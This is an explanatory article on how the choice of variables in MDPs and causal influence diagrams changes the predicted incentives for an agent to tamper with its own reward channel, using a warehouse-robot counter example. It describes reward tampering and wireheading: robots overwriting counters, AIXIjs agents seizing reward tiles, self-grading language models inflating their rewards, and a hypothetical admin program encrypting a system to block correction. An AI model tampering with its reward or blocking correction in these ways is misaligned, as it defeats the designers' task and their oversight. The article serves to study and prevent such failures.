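# Choosing variable boundaries when modeling an agent's own reward channel

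## The reward channel and how formal models represent it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system, or agent, takes actions and receives a number, the reward, that rates the results. Training strengthens behavior that led to high reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models.

A sensor, a program, a memory register or a human grader produces the reward or passes it on. An agent that can act on the world may be able to interfere with these too, and so raise its reward without doing the task. Researchers study this possibility with formal models, in which each variable stands for some part of the system. The modeler has to decide where one variable stops and the next begins, for instance whether "the reward" and "the register that holds the reward" are two variables or one. Two models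 of the same machine can lead to different conclusions about whether the agent has anything to gain from interference, only because the modelers drew those boundaries differently.

### The Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over time, so a good agent will accept a low reward now for higher ones later.

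The standard formal version of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a sequence of states $S_1, \ldots, S_m$ and actions $A_1, \ldots, A_{m-1}$. A transition function $T(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a reward $R_t$ to each state, and the agent looks for the behavior that maximizes the expected sum of the $R_t$. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks in it, so two diamonds and one rock earn a reward of 1.

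An MDP assumes that time comes in steps, the agent chooses its actions freely, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the transition probabilities don't change over time. These assumptions are fairly mild, because a modeler can use short time steps and make the state as large as necessary. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the position of dirt and furniture in a house, while for an agent acting in the wider world it might be the physical state of the universe.

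The more demanding assumption in an MDP is that the designer can assign each state a reward such that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. The reward function is part of the problem's definition, and no action can alter it. Textbooks place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This separation is true by definition in the model, but in a working system it depends on wiring, locks and file permissions, and may not hold.

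Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if the process measured what the designer wanted. When the reward function is at fault, they write the observed reward as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ and the intended reward as $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. The state is the same in both, and only the parameter $\Theta$, which fixes the scoring rule, differs.

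### From a packed box to a number

In a simple example, a warehouse robot earns one point for each box it packs. Each packed box slides onto a conveyor and interrupts a beam of light, and a sensor turns the interruption into a short voltage pulse. For each pulse, a program, the implemented reward function, adds one to a running total in a memory register, which serves as the counter. At the end of the shift, the training algorithm reads the register and adjusts the robot's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it observes.

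The reward process includes everything on this route, from the light beam to the training algorithm's input. The reward channel is the last part, which carries the finished reward to the learner. Here, it consists of the register and its connection to the training algorithm. In many systems, the reward process also includes a means for a person to correct the reward function along the way.

If the robot packs eight boxes, the register holds the bits 1000 and the learner receives the number 8. The bits, or strictly the electrical charges that store them, are the substrate, which is the physical or computational thing that carries the signal. The signal is the abstract value that people and programs take the substrate to carry, in this case "reward 8". The same signal could be carried by many other substrates, such as a text file or a slip of paper. What signal a substrate carries also depends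 on the convention used to read it, so a program that expected decimal digits would read 1000 as a thousand.

Engineers seldom need to distinguish the reward signal from its physical substrate, because under a fixed convention the signal changes only when the substrate does. Modelers need the distinction when deciding where to split the reward channel, that is, which of its parts to represent as separate variables. They could split it between any two successive parts, including between the register's bits and the value those bits stand for.

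### Separate agents and embedded agents

An MDP separates the agent from its environment and connects the two through a few fixed channels. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such an agent "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency* and give the example of Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Nothing in the game can touch him, and he never has to think of himself as part of it.

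The purest formal example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. At each step it receives an observation and a reward from the environment. The equations represent the reward only as a symbol and don't model a register that stores it or a wire that carries it.

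Real agents are more like Demski and Garrabrant's second character, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. They write that such an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The first and last of these features matter most for reward. The warehouse robot's counter is an object in the warehouse, so whatever can move a box might also be able to reach the counter.

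A modeler can describe an embedded machine with an MDP, even though an MDP represents the agent as separate from its environment. The register then becomes part of the state, but nothing in the MDP marks it as part of the reward process. Everitt and colleagues point out that one therefore cannot tell from a standard MDP whether an action tampers with the reward function. That depends on which part of the environment someone interprets as the reward function. Their own approach keeps the agent's decisions as free choices, as in an MDP, but places the reward machinery in the world, where those choices can affect it.

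### Causal influence diagrams and the path test

Formal models represent the reward channel with a causal influence diagram, which draws a decision problem as nodes and arrows, with no loops. Each node is a variable. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are utilities (the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximizes), and circles, or chance nodes, are all other variables. A solid arrow means one variable can causally affect another. A dotted arrow leads into a decision and marks information the agent has when it decides.

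The graph specifies only which variables may affect which. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from a full model, which also gives every node except the decisions a probability distribution conditional on the nodes that point to it. The distributions for decisions are left unspecified because the agent chooses them.

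A small example comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. A recommender system chooses posts so as to get clicks from a user:

> model of the user's opinions ⇢ posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

"Posts shown" is a square, "clicks" is a diamond, and the other two are circles. The dotted arrow means the system consults its model of the user before choosing posts. A second solid arrow runs from posts to clicks, because the posts also directly affect how much the user clicks. A third circle, the user's original opinions, has solid arrows into both the model and the later opinions.

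The designers want to know whether the system stands to gain from changing the user's opinions. In the paper's terms, they are asking about an instrumental control incentive, which exists on a variable $X$ when influencing $X$ is a means to utility. The definition relies on a hypothetical. Let the agent follow an optimal policy, but give $X$ alone the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while the actual decision's other effects go ahead as before. In the example, the user sees the posts the system actually chose but holds the opinions that a diet of apolitical posts would have produced. Call the resulting utility $U_{X_d}$. There is an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

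$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D],$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the agent knows when it decides.

Checking this inequality requires numbers, but the path test requires only the graph. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through $X$. The "only if" direction has a short proof. If no such path exists, either the decision cannot change $X$ or $X$ cannot change the utility, and in both cases swapping in a different value of $X$ makes no difference.

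The user's later opinions pass the test, so the system may have a reason to manipulate them. It might, for example, show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. The original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads to them from the decision, so the system has no incentive to control them. The paper then changes the objective so that the system earns reward for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The later opinions no longer lead to any utility node, so the incentive disappears, provided that the predictions concern the user as they were before seeing the posts.

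The theorem uses the word "admits" because a path shows only that some choice of numbers would create the incentive, and the true numbers may be different. If users click equally often whatever their opinions, the graph can still have an arrow from opinions to clicks, but the system gains nothing by changing those opinions. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state. A graph can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one is present. To prove that, a modeler has to supply the numbers and compare how much reward each option yields.

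The test reliably rules out an incentive only if the graph's missing arrows are correct, since each one assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another. If the modeler left out a route that exists in the real system, the test will miss a variable it should have flagged. The graph also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it is poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. It identifies the variables through which an agent could gain, but it doesn't show whether a particular trained system is capable enough to find and use those routes.

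The theorem covers a single decision, which is enough if that decision is the choice of a whole policy. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) outlines how to extend such criteria to several decisions. A useful rule for reward channels in that setting is that if every path from a variable to utility passes through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else.

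In this notation, an MDP has solid arrows from each state and action to the next state and from each state to its reward, and a dotted arrow from each state to the action the agent takes there. The diagram has no node for a sensor, program or register between state and reward. The path test applies only to nodes in the diagram, so it cannot single out any of the three.

### Names for reward failures

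Reward hacking means getting high observed reward without doing the intended task, and it includes both reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flawed reward process without changing it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites a boat in a racing game that learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of racing. In reward tampering, the agent changes the reward process itself. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly.

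The line between gaming and tampering depends on what one counts as the reward process. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, classifies overwriting a grading function as "reward tampering" but modifying tests as "evaluation gaming". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups test rewriting and reward tampering in one class of attacks on the environment. If the tests determine the reward, editing them changes the reward process and is tampering.

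The term "reward hacking" has a second ambiguity. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from cheating on a task that a user has set in a prompt. A language model can cheat on a user's task after training, when no reward channel is running.

"Wireheading," an older term for reward tampering, evokes electrodes in the brain. In an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center pressed a button to stimulate it and neglected to eat. Authors now differ in how broadly they use the word. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses it for an agent's intervention in the provision of its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to any manipulation of the measurement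 process.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves "wireheading" for direct interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as setting the reward register. It gives separate names to changing the reward function and to tampering with the function's inputs, as in the "delusion box", an imagined device through which an agent controls its own observations. According to the post, only an embedded agent can change the reward function or the register, whereas input tampering can arise wherever the reward function has an incomplete view of the world. Using "tampering" with the name of the part the agent changes avoids most of the confusion over these terms.

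### The box counter

Now suppose the warehouse robot can write to its own counter. In one shift it has time either to pack boxes or to overwrite the counter, and the learner receives the counter's final value.

| Action | Boxes packed | Counter reads |
|---|---|---|
| Pack | 8 | 8 |
| Overwrite the counter | 0 | 10 |

The designers intend to give one point for each packed box. Packing eight boxes therefore has an intended and observed reward of 8, while overwriting the counter has an intended reward of 0 and an observed reward of 10. A modeler might represent the boxes and the counter as a single node, give each its own node, or add further nodes for the sensor, the program and the number that reaches the learner. The incentives that the model predicts depend on this choice.

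## How one system yields different predicted incentives

### Three models of the box counter

The simplest model of the warehouse robot leaves the counter out and defines reward as the number of boxes packed:

> action → boxes packed → reward

In this boxes-only model, packing earns 8 and overwriting the counter earns 0, because a robot that spends its shift on the counter packs nothing. The model therefore predicts that the robot will pack. No choice of numbers can create a tampering incentive in this model, because actions affect reward only through the boxes. Even if overwriting could set the register to a million, it would still earn 0. The real learner, however, receives whatever the counter holds, so the modeler has used the intended reward where the observed reward should be.

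The merged model treats the boxes and the counter as a single state variable, as an ordinary MDP would:

> action → state → reward

Each state is a pair of numbers, the boxes packed and the counter's reading. Packing leads to (8, 8) and overwriting to (0, 10), and the reward is the second number. Overwriting gives the higher reward, so this model correctly identifies the robot's best option. The path test flags the state as something the robot may have an incentive to influence. But it would also flag the state for a robot that could only pack or stand idle, because that robot's diagram would be identical. The diagram shows only that the robot can affect something that matters to its reward, which is true of any robot that is rewarded for a task.

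The split model separates the boxes from the counter's setting, the rule that determines what the counter reads. Normally the rule is "count the packed boxes", and overwriting changes it to "stay at 10". The setting is a mechanism variable: it stands for how another variable depends on its causes. The diagram now has two routes between the same action and the same reward:

> action → boxes packed → reward
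>
> action → counter setting → reward

With $B$ for the boxes packed and $\Theta$ for the setting, the reward is

$$R(B, \Theta) = \begin{cases} B & \text{if } \Theta = \text{count} \\ 10 & \text{if } \Theta = \text{stay at 10.} \end{cases}$$

Overwriting again wins by 10 to 8, but this time the path test flags the counter's setting by name.

With the numbers filled in, the split model yields a stronger conclusion. To test for an instrumental control incentive, as Everitt and colleagues define it in *Agent Incentives*, the analyst starts from the best decision, here overwriting, and gives one variable the value it would have had under packing. If the setting goes back to "count" while the boxes stay at 0, the reward falls from 10 to 0, so there is an incentive on the setting. If the boxes go up to 8 while the setting stays at 10, the reward remains 10, so there is no incentive on the boxes,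 and the robot gains nothing from the work it was built to do. This conclusion can't be derived from the merged diagram because it has no separate variable for the boxes.

| Model | Reward for packing | Reward for overwriting | Predicted choice | Where the incentive lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | 8 | 0 | Pack | Boxes packed |
| Merged | 8 | 10 | Overwrite | State |
| Split | 8 | 10 | Overwrite | Counter setting |

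An incentive on the setting can be a reason to leave the counter alone rather than tamper with it. Suppose overwriting could raise the counter only to 7. Packing would then be best, but swapping in the overwritten setting would still change the reward from 8 to 7. The incentive remains because the definition requires only that the two rewards differ. The analyst has to compare the rewards to learn whether the incentive favors tampering.

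Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) write in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that an MDP with a modifiable reward function can be seen as an MDP whose state is split into two nodes, one for the reward function and one for everything else. They call the merged, one-node model coarse-grained and the split, two-node model fine-grained, and they leave the modeler to trade off detail against the big picture.

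The modeler's choice is still limited, because an accurate diagram has to get the causal relationships and statistical dependencies right. The merged and split models both do. The boxes-only model implies that once someone knows how many boxes the robot packed, learning what the robot did gives no further information about its reward. But a robot that packed nothing receives 0 if it stood idle and 10 if it overwrote the counter. The boxes-only model is therefore wrong as a model of the reward the learner receives, while the merged model is accurate but vague.

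### Why a standard MDP cannot identify tampering

The merged model predicts that the robot will overwrite its counter, but nothing in it marks overwriting as tampering. A different robot might be able to either stack 8 boxes or load 10 parcels onto a truck, with a reward equal to the number of items it handles, which is what its designers want to maximize. If each state lists the boxes stacked and then the items handled, stacking leads to (8, 8) and loading leads to (0, 10). This model has the same states, transitions and rewards as the merged model of the counter, even though loading parcels is honest work and overwriting a counter is tampering.

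Everitt and colleagues argue in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a standard MDP is not enough to determine whether an action is tampering. The analyst must also interpret some part of the environment as the reward function and list the conditions under which the designer expected that function to match the intended one, such as "the agent does not edit the source code". By their definition, an agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by causing one of those conditions to fail.

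Their formal model adds both to the MDP. With $\Theta_t$ for the implemented reward function and $\Theta_*$ for the intended one, a probability distribution

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$$

describes how the implemented function changes from one step to the next, through the agent's actions or through corrections by a user. A chosen subset of state–action pairs represents the designer's conditions. The designer would like the agent to earn reward along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, but the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ is open too.

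In a new version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, two floor tiles hold the rewards for the two kinds of object. When the agent stands on a tile, the corresponding reward flips between −1 and +1. The initial settings wrongly reward rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects them to reward diamonds. An agent that maximizes observed reward sets both rewards to +1 and then collects all the rocks and diamonds. Someone who knew only the MDP would see the two tiles as pieces of floor that happen to affect later rewards.

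The example also shows why the interpretation is not enough without the conditions. Walking past the user changes the implemented reward function, just as stepping on the tiles does, but the designer wanted the agent to meet the user. The warehouse has the same ambiguity if a technician recalibrates the counter whenever the robot docks. The split model shows that docking and overwriting both affect the counter's setting, but only the designer's conditions distinguish maintenance from tampering.

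### Leaving out, merging and splitting variables

A modeler can leave out a variable in two ways. The first, which statisticians call marginalizing out the variable, removes the node but keeps its effects. Removing the counter setting from the split model this way leaves a direct arrow from action to reward. Overwriting still earns the highest reward, 10, but the diagram no longer shows what the robot would change. The second way removes the node along with the route through it, which is the error in the boxes-only model and can cause the analyst to miss an incentive.

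Even careful marginalizing can leave a diagram with no correct way to connect related variables. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, give the example of a burglar alarm that prompts calls from both a security company and a neighbor. If the diagram omits the alarm, the two calls still tend to occur together, but neither causes the other, so no arrow between them would be right. The same would happen if the warehouse counter also supplied the manager's daily report. Whenever the counter miscounted, the reward and the report would both be wrong, but in a diagram without the counter, no arrow between them would be correct. Everitt and Hutter prefer merging, in which the combined variable takes over all the incoming and outgoing arrows of its parts.

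They also imagine how a missed incentive might be discovered. A program that administers a computer system is rewarded for the system's performance and integrity. While inspecting a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that tracks its own reward almost perfectly. It learns that changing this variable raises its reward by many orders of magnitude, and begins encrypting the system so that nobody can change the value back. A diagram with nodes for storage, network traffic and attacks would not have shown this incentive.

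To guard against this, Everitt and Hutter advise modelers to draw a node for every causal relationship that the agent can change, then consider whether each node could be misleading from the start and whether the agent could modify it. The advice is sound, but it assumes that modelers know what the agent can change, and they are usually uncertain about that. Few would have drawn an arrow for the code-execution bug in Super Mario, for example. As Everitt and colleagues note in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a diagram is often only an approximation of reality.

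For this reason, an older and cruder test is still useful. It flags any variable the agent would benefit from controlling, whether or not the agent can control it. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argue that this overstates incentives. Under the older test, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it cannot. They replaced this test with the path test.

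The two tests disagree if a modeler wrongly believes that the warehouse robot cannot reach its counter and so omits the arrow from action to setting. The newer path test then does not flag the setting, but the older test does, because a robot that gained control of the setting could earn 10 instead of 8. The path test is better for predicting what an agent will do if the arrows are right, but the older test is safer for deciding what to lock when the arrows are in doubt.

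Merging carries the opposite risk, because it can create a path that does not exist. Suppose the robot can change the language of its display, and a separate number that it cannot change sets the points earned per box. Both values sit in one settings file. Drawn separately, neither invites interference: the robot can't reach the points, and the language doesn't affect the reward. Drawn as one node, they form a path:

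> action → settings file → reward

The path test now admits an incentive to interfere with the file, but this incentive is spurious and appears only in the diagram. Once the modeler fills in the numbers, nothing the robot can do to the file changes the reward.

In *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs*, Tabell, Nykänen and colleagues (2026) use a condition called coherence to identify when merging variables is safe in causal graphs generally. A group of variables is coherent if every outside variable with an arrow into the group has a directed path through the group to every outside variable that receives an arrow from the group. Merging a coherent group creates no new directed connections between the variables outside it. The settings file fails this condition because no path leads from the action through the file's contents to the reward.

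The boxes and the counter setting pass the coherence test because each lies on a path from action to reward. Coherence rules out false paths, but it doesn't make a merged diagram informative. Merging the boxes with the setting still hides the difference between packing and tampering. Tabell and colleagues designed their method to preserve answers about causal effects between the remaining variables, but an analyst of tampering often cares about a variable inside the group.

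Merging can also produce a loop, which causal influence diagrams do not allow. If the robot reads its counter at noon before deciding how to spend the afternoon, the noon reading affects the decision and the decision affects the evening reading. A single node for the counter would then be both a cause and an effect of the decision. Modelers avoid this by giving the counter a separate variable at each time.

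Splitting a variable reveals a hidden path, but the modeler must then decide which arrows each new variable receives. If the modeler draws an arrow from the robot's action to the setting of a read-only counter, the split model predicts an incentive that doesn't exist. Leaving out that arrow when the counter is writable omits a real incentive, as in the boxes-only model. Splitting also assumes that the two parts can vary separately, which is true of boxes and a counter's setting but may not be true of a register's bits and the number they encode.

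### Partly embedded agents

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) splits the reward process one step at a time, starting from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. In the standard formulation, AIXI can influence its observations and rewards only through the environment's state, so it cannot tamper with them directly.

Majha and colleagues keep the agent but draw extra arrows from its action to the parts that deliver observations and rewards. They call an agent with any such arrow partially embedded. Their sequence of diagrams contains six possible targets:

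| What the agent changes | What it does | When this can raise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum | Always |
| Reward function | Gives every input the maximum reward | When the function computes the reward |
| Observation | Supplies the highest-scoring observation | When reward depends on observations |
| Observation function | Makes every state produce that observation | When reward depends on observations |
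| Belief | Adopts the highest-scoring belief | When reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief-update function | Reads all evidence as supporting that belief | When reward depends on beliefs |

The rows about observations show that adding one arrow can change the predicted incentives, even though the machine stays the same. In an early diagram, the reward function takes the true state of the world as its input, a common assumption in the literature. The agent can alter its observations but has no incentive to, because no path leads from them to reward. Majha and colleagues then point out that a real reward function never has access to the true state, only to some observation of it. They redraw the diagram with an arrow from observation to reward, which gives the agent an incentive to alter both the observation and the observation function. The warehouse program likewise detects boxes only through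 pulses from a sensor.

They are less sure about beliefs. If an agent's belief is stored in memory that the agent can edit, the agent could write in whichever belief scores highest. Updating by Bayes' rule would seem to leave the agent no choice about what it believes, but they leave open whether exact Bayesian updating would prevent such edits.

From these diagrams they build a definition of vulnerability that compares an agent with its fully separate, or "dualistic", counterpart. A dualistic agent's action has an arrow to the state of the environment and to nothing else. Let $\Pi^D(q)$ be the set of policies for the dualistic agent in environment $q$, and $\Pi^P(q)$ the set for the partially embedded one. The embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

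$$\Pi^D(q) \neq \Pi^P(q)$$

in every environment, leaving aside "simple" ones in which either set already contains every possible policy. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets never overlap. The paper does not spell out whether a set contains the policies an agent could follow or those it would choose. The second reading fits the abstract better, which speaks of agents that "choose to behave differently" from dualistic ones. It also makes the definition more useful, since merely having an extra option would otherwise count as a vulnerability.

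In the warehouse, the dualistic counterpart is a robot whose actions cannot affect the counter's setting. It packs, while the real robot overwrites the setting, so their behavior differs as the definition requires, at least in this one environment. Comparing behavior avoids the need to inspect how the agent represents its reward internally.

The comparison still depends on the diagram. In the merged model, the counter is part of the state, so the robot's action has an arrow only to the state. The robot therefore counts as dualistic and cannot be wirehead-vulnerable, even though it overwrites its counter. In the split model, the same robot is partially embedded, and the comparison identifies it as wirehead-vulnerable. A modeler has to draw the boundary around the reward process before using the definition to classify an agent.

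A more recent formal model has the same dependence. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* defines "task-focused" actions as those that affect what the reward function observes only by changing the underlying state. Formally, such an action $a$ satisfies $O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s')$, where $O$ gives the probability of observation $o$ once the world is in state $s'$. The paper proves that manipulation beats every task-focused action if manipulation is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while task-focused actions yield at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. The advantage is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however much the agent discounts the future. If the warehouse rewards are rescaled so that overwriting the counter earns 1 and packing earns 0.8, overwriting leads by at least 0.2. But this example treats the counter as separate from the state. If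 the state includes the counter, overwriting affects the observation only by changing the state, so it is task-focused.

Majha and colleagues tested their diagrams with AIXIjs, an open-source simulator that approximates AIXI by sampling many possible futures before each action. The agent searches a grid of 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 tiles for a dispenser that gives reward with a set probability. It loses a little reward when it moves and more when it bumps into a wall. It knows the layout except for the dispenser's location.

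An earlier demonstration in *AIXIjs* (2017) added a special tile that replaces all later rewards with the largest safe integer in JavaScript, about $10^{16}$. Majha and colleagues reproduced it and built three variants. One changes the reward function so that every state gives the maximum reward. Another replaces the agent's observations so that the agent seems to be surrounded by the most rewarding tiles. A third changes the observation function to the same effect.

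In all four cases the simulated agent went to the tile and tampered, which is consistent with the diagrams. Agents with limited computing power did not always spot the opportunity, but with a long enough planning horizon they tampered consistently. The paper reports example runs but no success rates.

These results confirm that a capable planner will use a profitable route that its designers built into a small world. They are weaker evidence for the diagrams, because all four tiles were cases where a diagram allowed an incentive and the gain was enormous. A harder test would offer the agent a tile that alters its observations in a world where reward does not depend on observations, and check whether the agent ignores it. Majha and colleagues also didn't simulate tampering with beliefs.

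They acknowledge that their definition may condemn some helpful behavior. A robot that wiped dust off the conveyor's light sensor would count as wireheading, because it would be changing its observation function, which its dualistic counterpart could never do. They also do not know how to reliably tell a vulnerable agent from a strongly vulnerable one. Their framework assumes that everyone agrees on what the agent's actions and observations are, but in some systems even the agent's boundary is a matter of choice, as when one learned component scores another.

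### The objection that the drawing changes nothing

A skeptic might reply that these differing predictions are harmless, because the engineer's choice of diagram doesn't affect whether the robot overwrites its counter.

About the robot, the skeptic is right. But the engineer has to decide how to build the warehouse, and that decision rests on a prediction. An engineer with the boxes-only model expects eight packed boxes and leaves the register writable. One with the merged model expects trouble, but the diagram gives no hint of which part to protect. With the split model, the engineer can work out the effect of making the register read-only. Deleting the arrow from action to setting leaves overwriting with a reward of 0, so packing wins by 8 to 0. (Other remedies change what the agent optimizes instead of what it can reach.)

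The merged and split models predict the same choice, so the split adds nothing to that one prediction. The split becomes useful when the system changes. To predict behavior with a read-only register, a user of the merged model would have to rewrite the table of transitions, and working out which entries to change requires treating the boxes and the counter separately.

An experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* illustrates the difference between changing a diagram of a system and changing the system itself. The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on tasks that included writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. In two conditions, the model produced an answer and then graded that answer. The prompts were identical, but in one condition the grade became the reward, while in the other the reward came from an outside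 measure of quality and the grade had no effect.

When Llama's grade of its own summaries became its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. Training on the outside measure without self-grading gave a quality of about 0.20. The researchers had changed a real causal link, and behavior changed as a result. A modeler who left the grade out of the diagrams for both self-grading conditions could not have explained why their results differed.

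The experiment also shows a limit of incentive analysis. Self-grades on summaries exceeded measured quality by 0.92 when grades affected reward, and still by about 0.55 when they did not. The overconfidence in the second case must have had another source. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict an agent's behavior without knowing its inner workings. They assume the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals, which doesn't account for habits left over from earlier training.

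The choice of variables does change what the machine does when the machine itself plans with the resulting model. According to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), an influence diagram can describe the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimizes, which may differ from the true structure of the environment. Suppose an engineer programs the warehouse robot to plan with the boxes-only model. It will compare 8 with 0 and pack, even though it could overwrite the register and get 10. A diagram of the warehouse alone would wrongly predict that this robot tampers. If the robot later learned from experience that rewards follow the counter, its plans could change even if the warehouse stayed the same.

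## When a physical carrier and its signal can be separate variables

Modeling the boxes and the counter's setting as separate variables exposed the warehouse robot's incentive to tamper. A modeler who hopes to learn more by also separating the counter's reading from the electrical charges that store it first needs to check that the two meet causal modeling's requirements for separate variables, since two descriptions of a machine do not always make two variables.

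### What a variable must allow

An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ represents a claim about what happens to $Y$ under an intervention on $X$, which means setting $X$ from outside and overriding whatever normally determines it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, point out that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once the modeler has chosen them, the world determines which equations between them are correct. A choice of variables is bad if the interventions it implies make no sense, because then no fact about the world makes the equations correct or incorrect.

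It must therefore be clear how to measure each variable and how to set it. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) point out that it is not obvious which of the many policies that affect gross national product would count as interventions on it. Even "today's temperature" could mean the temperature of the air right around the sensor or the average over the region. The two mostly agree when people only observe them, but they differ if someone warms the sensor with a lamp.

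"The reward" can mean the number in the register or the number in the training algorithm's memory. The two normally match, but "set the reward to 10" has no definite meaning until the modeler picks one. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, note that some interventions have no well-defined counterpart in the real world, and suggest restricting a model to a stated set of interventions. That set limits how coarse or fine the model can be.

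Halpern and Hitchcock add that the values of different variables must not be logically related. Their example is Martha, who says "hello" loudly. If one variable represents whether she says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, a modeler could try to set the first to "no" and the second to "yes", which is impossible. Saying "hello" doesn't cause her to say it loudly, even though she could not have said it loudly without saying it.

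The values of a single variable must exclude one another. A variable for the source of a counter's reading, with the values "packing" and "tampering", breaks this rule because a robot could pack four boxes and then add six points by hand. The variable would have no value for that case.

*Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) addresses how to treat causes when one variable's value determines another's without causing it. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, generalizes the ban on logical relations into a requirement of independent fixability, which means that every combination of the variables' possible values must be possible, with a separate intervention setting each variable. Janzing and Garrido Mejia observe that the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else fail this test because they have to add up to 24.

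Two parts of a machine meet the requirement if some intervention could in principle make their values differ, even if those values have always matched in practice.

### Constitution and causation

Suppose the warehouse register sends its total to the learner over a wire at 0.1 volts per point, so eight packed boxes produce 0.8 volts. If the modeler defines the reward as the number this voltage encodes, then 0.8 volts and a reward of 3 cannot occur together, however the warehouse is built. The voltage and the reward therefore fail the test of independent fixability and cannot both be variables in one causal diagram.

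An arrow from the voltage to the reward would treat what the reward is made of as its cause. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) distinguish between constituting something and causing it, using images. The pixels in a digital image constitute a horizontal bar, much as atoms constitute a table, but they do not cause it. One thing can cause another only if we can manipulate the two independently, at least to some extent, and nobody can add a bar to an image without changing any pixels.

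The mistaken arrow can lead to bad engineering. A designer who sees

> action → voltage → reward

might look for a way to protect the second arrow, so that the robot could alter the voltage without altering the reward. There is nothing there to protect. Whoever controls the voltage already controls the reward.

The reward can have effects even if the voltage fully accounts for them. The causal exclusion argument in philosophy denies this, but Woodward replies that it relies on mistaken assumptions about which variables to hold fixed. To test whether the reward has an effect beyond the voltage's, an experimenter would have to change the reward while keeping the voltage at 0.8, which the definition rules out. Because that experiment is impossible, it can't provide evidence that the reward has no effect. The modeler can use either description, but not both in the same diagram.

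The voltage on a reward wire and the reward itself can be separate variables if "reward" refers to something with its own physical basis, such as a number in the learner's memory. A converter at the learner's end of the wire measures the voltage and stores that number. If the converter is faulty, or a program writes to the memory directly, the memory can hold 3 while the wire carries 0.8 volts. Because the two can differ in this way, each can be its own variable, with an arrow from the voltage to the number representing the converter. Strictly speaking, this separates two physical carriers, the wire and the memory, rather than a carrier and its signal.

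The convention for reading bits can vary while the bits stay the same, so a modeler can make it a variable. But the bits and the convention together determine the signal, so no intervention can change the signal while holding both fixed. If a program applies the convention, it stores its output somewhere, and that output can be a separate variable.

### Ambiguous interventions

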